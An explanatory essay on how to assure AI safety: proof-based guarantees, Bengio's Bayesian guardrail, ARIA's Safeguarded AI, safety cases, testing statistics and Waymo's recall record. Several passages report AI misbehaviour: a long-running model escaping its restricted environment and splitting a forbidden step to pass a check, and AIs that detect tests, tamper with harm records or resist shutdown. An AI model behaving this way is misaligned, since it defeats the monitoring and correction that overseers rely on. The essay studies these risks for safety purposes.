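Let q be the probability that the system has reached the hazard by a given time. B equals 1 in those cases, so they contribute q to the expected value. All other cases contribute a positive amount, so q cannot exceed 3⁻¹⁰, which is 1 in 59,049. This bound is the same for any length of time, so it also applies to the chance of ever reaching the hazard.

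In the framework's terms, the two drift probabilities are the world model, "never reach k = 10" is the property to check, and B is a *certificate*, an object that makes the claim easy to verify. Finding B may take ingenuity, but anyone can check it with a line of arithmetic. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a *supermartingale*, and Dalrymple lists certificates of this type among those an AI might produce for far more complicated systems.

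The same certificate also covers systems other than the one it was designed for. The bound holds as long as the chance of drifting towards the hazard never exceeds 0.25, even if that chance varies from moment to moment, because the expected value of B then cannot rise. This is why a world model can safely return a set of distributions. But if the true chance is 0.3 at every step, the probability of ever reaching the hazard rises to about 1 in 4,800.

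A change that looks harmless can do more damage. Suppose a floor at k = 0 holds the system in place whenever it would have drifted further away. The system now keeps returning to within ten steps of the hazard and is certain to reach it eventually. At the floor, the expected value of B rises by half of 3⁻¹⁰ in one step, so the permanent guarantee no longer holds. A temporary guarantee still holds, because the chance of reaching the hazard over 100 steps is at most 51 × 3⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,160. Approving a system for a limited period is useful in this situation.

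### Proof against an adversary

Unlike drift, a hostile and very capable AI would look for whatever the designers had missed. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is then "the only path to controllable AGI". However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Other kinds of evidence give less protection, because a clever adversary can fake it and manipulate what people believe.

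A proof is also much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may require a powerful AI. But a program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a language mathematicians use for machine-checked proofs. People can understand a program that short even if they don't understand the AI or its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an untrusted AI write both the software and the proof that it is safe, but not the checker.

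They apply this to a terrorist group that wants an AI to design a virus and help release it. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs with a proof of safety. The computer chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require their own proof. Tamper-resistant hardware would enforce each rule. Much of the safety in this plan depends on the machines around the AI, and the plan works only if nearly all dangerous equipment has such checks.

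Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for proof. A network would learn the task, and other tools would then extract what it had learned as code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated method turned the result into a short Python program. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. However, much of what a large network learns may lack the short, exact description that addition has.

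Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that no other path exists rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they infer that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. The inference has two gaps. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that anyone can find it, so a system may be safe even though nobody has proved it. And if the axioms describe the hardware incompletely, the failure may occur only in some other world that fits them, not in the actual one.

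Tegmark and Omohundro write in their summary that theirs is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, this is close to true by definition, and the disagreement is over whether people should accept anything weaker. Tegmark and Omohundro think people should not when the stakes include extinction. Both also co-authored the later, more moderate paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows for other routes to a guarantee and recommends funding cheaper methods, such as testing, alongside proof.

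### When nobody knows which model is right

A proof about one world model is of little use if several models fit the evidence but give different estimates of the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound the risk without deciding which model is true. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. A majority vote could go wrong, because that member might be in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate.

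Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method gives each one a *prior* probability and updates it on the data to get a *posterior* probability. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept.

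| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01% |
| B | 0.25 | 1% |
| C | 0.05 | 40% |

In this invented example, the weighted average chance of harm is about 2.3 per cent. A smaller α makes the guardrail more cautious. If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C and estimates the risk at 1 per cent. If α is 0.01, it keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 40 per cent.

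Suppose the true theory has prior probability p, and the designers will tolerate a probability δ that the guardrail ever underestimates the chance of harm. By the theorem, if α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, for any action at any time. The proof relies on the same tool used for the drifting system. Here the quantity whose expected value never rises is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, so that posterior is unlikely ever to become very small. The result holds even if conditions change over time, but only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

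Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A lever that paid out too much made the machine explode, representing a conflict between profit and safety. An agent had up to 25 pulls and learned about the levers from their payouts, while the guardrail blocked pulls whose estimated risk was too high. Because the 1,024 possible theories about the payouts were all equally likely at first, α would have to be below 1 in 20,480 for a 5 per cent chance of failure.

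With α close to zero, the guardrail vetoed almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it allowed nearly everything, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. The theorem gives no assurance once α exceeds 1 in 1,024, so a guardrail may be useful only at settings where the guarantee no longer applies. The choice of risk threshold also matters, because an agent that accepts a 10 per cent risk of death on every pull has a 93 per cent chance of dying within 25 pulls, even if it knows each risk exactly.

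This approach needs no written definition of harm, but it does need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. They also consider the possibility that an AI could tamper with the record of harm. The theory "harm has occurred" and the theory "the system has recorded harm" make identical predictions until the recording fails, so data alone will not favour the right one. A cautious guardrail would keep both theories. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt. The problems they leave open include how to estimate the posteriors efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a guardrail that is itself a neural network.

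Bengio has since built an organisation around this idea, launching the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to have no goals and to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that the system would treat a written statement as evidence that someone said it, not as fact. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm, and reject the action if so.

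A neural network that served as such a guardrail might acquire goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, addresses this risk with a formal argument that a system trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. The training should make its predictions cautious where it is uncertain, and the constraints that keep it accurate should also penalize coordinated deception. The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, so someone could still build it into an agent and give that agent a harmful task.

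In 2026, Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he now believed an honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and think it may come too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. By mid-2026, the work had moved from a theorem about an idealised guardrail to a formal case for a particular kind of predictor. This is progress on one of the open problems, but the new guarantee concerns the predictor's motives rather than the probability of harm, which the earlier guarantee quantified.

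### The British attempt to build a gatekeeper

The main practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, its first director, set out the plan in 2024. He wanted to build a *gatekeeper*, a set of AI tools and human checks that would let an autonomous AI run only after a proof that it met its specification.

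Dalrymple planned to use advanced AI models at every stage. Some would help experts write mathematical models of a particular setting, such as an electricity grid, and specifications of what must not happen there. People would audit every change, much as programmers review each other's code. Other AI models would search for proofs, which a small, formally verified program would check. A training process would then adjust the autonomous AI until a proof succeeded. Whereas tests give an average over the questions someone thought to ask, the final claim would have the form "under every condition in this family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent".

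The programme had three parts, and Dalrymple aimed each of them at an objection:

- Tools for writing models and specifications would answer people who think nobody can formally define safety in the real world.
- Machine-learning research would answer those who think provably safe AI couldn't compete on performance.
- Applications would answer those who think nobody would use it.

Dalrymple hoped to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing or supply chains, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. His larger, political ambition was for competitors in the AI race to agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. His simplified model of the race suggested that they could all gain from such an agreement if provable safety took less than 15 years to achieve and delivered more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way.

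The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He had planned to fund a team to develop the machine-learning skills the gatekeeper needed, but he now expected ordinary commercial models to have many of those skills soon. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the funding. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million set aside for it into the tools.

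ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as power grids, and gave priority to cybersecurity. It had meant to show that access to AI through a gatekeeper could be much less risky than access through a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and AI's rapid advance had proved that assumption wrong.

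Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The main problem it addresses is that AI agents write software far faster than people can check it. The programme is building open-source tools that let large numbers of agents produce software, hardware designs and scientific models together with proofs of their properties. As the agents take over the proving, people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes would do the most damage. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

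Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Verifying that software took a great deal of human labour, which AI may now replace. ARIA's 2026 funding call also invited teams to attack the verified systems, so its programme uses testing as well as proof.

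The claim that ARIA's programme will test has become narrower, although ARIA says its belief in the original vision is unchanged and the programme's tools now cover more kinds of system. The 2024 plan was to prove that an autonomous AI would keep its effects on the world within agreed limits. The current work concentrates on proving that particular things made by AI, mainly software, have particular properties. For example, a verified firewall can keep intruders out even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy, because the check doesn't depend on the AI's intentions. However, verifying the firewall gives no assurance about anything else the AI does.

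ARIA stopped funding specialised machine learning because general models were improving so fast, and it gave up on an early consensus because the politics looked unpromising. Neither reason counts against the mathematics. Still, the programme cancelled the work meant to show that a learned controller with a proven bound could outperform uncertified rivals, which was to have been the main evidence that the full approach can compete. Ammann keeps certified control of physical systems as a later goal. She also writes that AI's usefulness to the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she leaves open whether the programme should assume that they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

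## The case for testing, releasing and correcting

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly tested each model, released it to a limited group, watched what it did and corrected what went wrong, rather than waiting for proof of good outcomes. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning behind this policy, called *iterative deployment*. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. Developers would then get little practice beforehand, which was a reason to treat each model more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI did this when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying how people use the current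 one.

The argument depends on the next system resembling the current one, and OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, who thought the document favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer could accept that people learn from using a system and still demand evidence of safety before each release.

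In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues against relying on proof. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks some of its advocates overclaim. Even a small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem by checking a system's effects in a world model, but someone must then show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He also doubts that verified software could replace capable AI, because machine learning will still do some tasks better and anyone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by adding a loop that carries them out.

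Testers don't always need a list of possible failures or a full specification. With the testing tool Hypothesis, a programmer states a property that should always hold, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and the tool generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. If it finds none, the property might still fail on inputs it didn't try.

### Correcting a cause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of learning from limited release. The company gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that the existing tests had not caught. In one task, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them publicly. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding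 a way out of its restricted environment and did so. In another task, it got past an automated check by dividing a forbidden step into parts that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access and looked for causes instead of only blocking these two manoeuvres. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

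Better memory for instructions should help in situations that nobody has seen, whereas a ban on one manoeuvre would not. The evidence that it did is weak, because the replay used situations that had already gone wrong, and a few weeks without incident can't rule out rare failures. OpenAI also withdrew the public post quickly but couldn't fully undo it, because other people had already copied the method into their own entries. In this case, the leaked method was only a better way to train a small language model.

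### Bridges and aircraft

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers have learned from failures for as long as they have built things. Nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi prescribed death for a builder whose badly constructed house collapsed and killed its owner.

The history of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State supports both sides. The bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had calculated that it could bear the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but they had not considered that wind could make such a slender deck twist with growing force. Under their model of the wind, they could have proved the bridge safe. The collapse revealed what the model had left out. Engineers then studied the aerodynamics and tested models of later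 suspension bridges in wind tunnels, and the theory let them apply the lesson to bridges of other shapes without waiting for those to collapse.

Commercial aviation has a formal system for learning this way. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators examine them, and the American regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

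A simplified calculation shows why, and also when the argument fails. Suppose a system starts with N faults and each failure exposes one of them. The repair removes that fault with probability s and introduces a new one with probability r. Each failure then reduces the number of faults by s − r on average, so the expected number of failures before no faults remain is

N/(s − r)

If a system has ten faults, with s = 0.8 and r = 0.1, engineers should expect about 14 failures. They should expect 100 if r is 0.7, and infinitely many if r is as large as s. Critics of patching in effect claim that r is close to s for a capable AI, because the AI responds to each prohibition by choosing another harmful option, which a repaired aircraft doesn't do.

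The people running the system must also survive those failures. Aviation rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, which means many faults are first discovered in minor incidents.

### Layers that each have gaps

OpenAI takes aerospace, nuclear power and driverless cars as models for *defence in depth*, which means stacking safeguards so that an accident can happen only if all of them fail. Its layers include safety training, monitoring after release and information security. No layer has to be perfect. If three safeguards each miss one harmful act in ten, and their misses are independent, only one harmful act in a thousand gets past all three.

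It is hard to make safeguards fail independently. If 2 per cent of harmful acts are of a kind that none of the three safeguards can detect, at least that share gets through, twenty times the 0.1 per cent expected if failures were independent. When OpenAI's long-running model split a forbidden step into parts, a second check on single actions would probably have missed it too. A monitor that looked at the whole sequence had a better chance of catching it because it worked differently.

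Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust as possible in the AI itself and surround it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. This is difficult for a driverless car, because a guard meant to prevent collisions needs machine learning to detect other vehicles, and may make the same mistakes as the system it guards.

### How developers build a safety case

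Developers need a way to decide whether their tests, corrections and layers add up to enough. Six British industries use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. For a company that wants its own staff to use AI agents for writing code, their six steps would go roughly as follows:

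1. Define the whole system and how the company will use it, including the agents, the monitoring software and the people who review alerts.
2. Replace "it won't cause a catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the model.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one agent together with its monitor.
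5. Identify the ways each part could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and argue that each is unlikely enough.
6. Do the same for outcomes that several parts could cause together.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for the last two steps. Developers can argue that the AI is incapable of causing the harm, that controls such as monitoring would prevent it, that the AI reliably behaves as intended, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Developers will probably have to move through these arguments in order as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments on whether they are practical now, how strong they are, and whether they can be used for very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three criteria.

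A safety case depends on foresight wherever someone has to think of the possible outcomes and what could lead to them. Suppose it lists ten threats and shows that each has at most a 0.01 per cent chance of happening. The chance that any of the ten happens is then at most 0.1 per cent, whether or not they are independent. This estimate leaves out any eleventh threat that nobody thought of, however likely it is. The argument from incapability has a similar weakness, because it relies on a *red team*, people who play the attackers, to think of strategies about as good as those that real users or the AI might find.

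Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. The idea comes from an analysis of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. They also want auditors to keep monitoring the system while it is in use and to revoke its approval if later evidence suggests it is unsafe.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a safety case whose main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and evaluates each new version of its software and hardware against them. The evidence covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and fleet operations. Waymo then uses crash records to check whether this process approved the right versions.

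### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95 per cent confidence, a tester finds the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, without a world model or knowledge of how the system works.

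The amount of testing needed rises quickly as the required failure rate falls. An airliner should have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flying hours. To show this, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than three centuries of continuous flight by a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

Aviation engineers make up for limited testing by examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that n hours without failure, with no other information, give only about even odds of getting through another n. But if engineers have studied a design closely enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, n hours without failure make a further 10n likely. An aircraft can then be approved in stages. Ten thousand hours of tests support the 100,000 hours that a small early fleet might fly in its first year, and that year's experience supports the next.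 Much of the confidence comes from understanding the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is currently infeasible for machine learning. They also regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

The 3/n rule also assumes that future trials will be like past ones. New software, new surroundings, or users who try harder than the testers did to make the system misbehave can make an old record irrelevant. An AI that can tell when people are testing it is a worse problem, because it may behave well only until it sees a good opportunity to do harm. If such an AI recognises 99 per cent of tests, only 100 out of 10,000 clean tests show how it acts when it believes nobody is testing it, so the bound for those occasions is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If it recognises every test, the record gives no bound. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers will need fundamental advances in research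 to rule this out.

### Formal rules for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because engineers have applied both proof and road testing to them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, argued that counting miles could never be enough. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they assumed. They calculated that showing this would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, and under the 3/n rule the distance is three times as long. Changing one line of the planning software could mean starting the test again.

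Simulation doesn't remove the difficulty, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one version of the software may still leave out an odd manoeuvre by the next version that confuses human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also distrusted tests based on a list of scenarios, because engineers may tune the car to those scenarios.

Their alternative was a set of formal rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They didn't try to prove that a car would never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it. They wanted to prove that the car would never cause one. The rules formalise five pieces of common sense:

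- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you cannot see well.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

Under the first rule, a car following another in the same direction must keep a distance of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. The first three terms add up to the longest distance the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. The cars can't be touching while the gap is at least d. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond and brake, and d is by definition long enough for it to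 avoid a collision. The same reasoning applies each time this happens, so the rear car never hits the front one.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 1 second to respond (ρ), during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared (a), and then brakes at 4 or more (b). The front car is assumed to brake at no more than 8 (B). The safe distance is then 56.5 metres. If the front car can actually brake at 10, the rear car needs 61.5 metres, so at 56.5 it may crash even though it obeyed the rule. Designers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then be 81.5 metres, and cars that left so much room would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the values of ρ, a, b and B.

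*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. It also tests the resulting code in simulations, which can reveal cases that the formal model got wrong.

RSS also assumes that the car sees the road correctly, and Mobileye relied on testing and redundant sensors for this. Its researchers estimated that the redundancy would reduce the recorded driving they needed to about 100,000 hours. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If two independent sensing systems each make a dangerous mistake once in 32,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers can establish each system's rate with about 95,000 hours free of dangerous mistakes. But if one mistake in a thousand has a cause that affects both systems, such as fog, the combined rate will be about thirty times higher than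 one in a billion hours.

### What happened on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences it published.

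| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are few enough that luck could have affected the rate. With three failures instead of none, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 7.75/n, or 0.029 serious crashes per million miles. The human figure is 0.21, so Waymo's cars do much better even at the upper bound. Deaths are harder to judge. If the cars had driven the whole distance without a fatal crash, the bound would still be 11 per billion miles, about the same as the American average, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at a little over 10. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to assess deaths separately.

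The record has other limits. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. The miles therefore come from a mix of old and new versions. *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024 found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin.

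Even so, waiting for a proof can allow injuries that an earlier release would have prevented. If the taxi rides replaced human driving mile for mile, they prevented about 840 crashes with injuries. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven far fewer miles. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, attributes the failures to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes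 gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo addressed both causes and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November and that three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It also issued two recalls, which apparently covered all 4,488 of its cars. One was for the closed-lane problem and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that one of the problems still had no fix at the end of the month.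 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

An earlier correction on ordinary streets had also fallen short. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now handled such buses better than human drivers. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

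These failures can recur without the mechanism that critics of patching describe, in which the car searches for ways around its rules. Waymo's engineers identified plausible causes and corrected them, but the same kind of failure came back. The company evaluates each new version before release, so the software in the cars that entered the closed lanes had presumably passed. The failures stayed tolerable because Waymo owns every car and could take the whole fleet off the freeways while it looked for a better correction.

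RSS would not have covered this case either, because its five rules do not mention closed lanes. A car could obey all of them and still drive into one, but it would have to avoid hitting any workers it detected there. A general rule against causing collisions can therefore limit the harm from a failure that nobody listed, provided the car recognises the people in front of it.

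## Guarantees that need neither a list of failures nor a full description of the good

Some researchers look for properties of AI in general that, like the rule against causing collisions, are narrow enough to define but broad enough to rule out many failures at once. Several of them are also prominent critics of patching, and they took their model from computer security.

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) presents the idea as a fictional dialogue. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to align very capable AI. The security expert in the dialogue distinguishes two ways of protecting a computer. The first, *ordinary paranoia*, is to imagine attacks and block each one. The second, a deeper skill, is to set out the system's *safety-story*, Yudkowsky's term for the reasons to believe the system is secure, and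 then remove as many assumptions from that story as possible.

An ordinary paranoid programmer protects a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk, but an attacker who can read the whole disk gets both. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because a bug that exposes one key will probably expose the rest. A programmer with the deeper skill stores only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file, by whatever means, doesn't get a password that the system will accept, although they may be able to guess a weak one.

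The dialogue also explains why random tests can miss what an attacker finds. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a tester trying a billion random inputs a second will not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. Yudkowsky attributes the danger to the search rather than to the attacker's hostility. On this view, an AI that searches hard for a high score could reach such an input without intending harm.

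A safety-story should contain only plain facts. The dialogue replaces the hope that "nobody can guess the password" with claims that people can check: every password is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and an attacker keeps going for less than a month on fewer than 300,000 connections. If these claims hold, the attacker gets at most about 800 billion guesses and has at most about a one in 1,400 chance of success. This bound holds for any order of guesses, but it doesn't cover an attacker who reads a password from the computer's memory just after the user types it.

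Extra layers of defence are useful as a fallback, but they can also weaken a system. Yudkowsky gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. As a side effect, no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker who suspected that a message contained a certain ten-letter phrase could therefore rule out about a third of its possible positions by checking whether any letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the encrypted message.

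### Removing an assumption about AI

The dialogue applies this thinking to an AI that might improve overnight while nobody is watching. Yudkowsky would have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set amount until a programmer approves the progress, instead of debating how fast an AI can improve. The design would then be safe at any speed, provided that the measurement and the suspension work. That condition is hard to meet because, unlike a stolen password file, which does nothing to help the thief, an AI that gains from continuing may have a reason to understate its progress.

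Like other critics of patching, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expect a system to get around any penalty for deception. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they therefore look for a way of reasoning that never gives a system an incentive to deceive. They describe a *corrigible* system as one that reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, and so accepts correction.

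Their test case is the *shutdown problem*, which is to design preferences that make an AI shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Under one proposal, *utility indifference*, designers make up the score the AI would lose by shutting down. If it expects a score of 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, they add 10 whenever someone presses the button. The AI then expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by interfering, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Soares and Fallenstein considered the technique only a partial solution, but designers can at least state the problem without describing a good future.

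### What MIRI expected from proofs

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) uses the record of "provably secure" encryption to reject the idea that MIRI's researchers were promising an AI with provably good effects. People often assumed this because the researchers criticised patching and favoured mathematics.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could factor a very large number. Nobody had proved that factoring was hard, so the security rested on an assumption. The proof also left out some of what an attacker could do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Other attackers have used error messages, or the power a computer draws while it decrypts. A proof can also be wrong.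 In 2007 a team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break.

MIRI concludes that nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof has no errors. It held that an AI proved correct "might work", which is far more modest than the promise people attributed to MIRI. It also held that an AI without a proof "definitely won't work". This is a strong claim, and the post supports it mainly by citing the problem's difficulty and the stakes.

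The misunderstanding had some basis, since Yudkowsky had written about "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. MIRI believes that he meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. In 2005 he had explained why proofs appealed to him for an AI that rewrites its own code. If each step of an informal argument is right 99.99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, an argument of 10,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no error. A formal proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten, so long as the system of logic is consistent. Without such proofs, small risks of error would accumulate as the AI repeatedly modified itself. MIRI also suggested that engineers might need to verify only the top layer of control.

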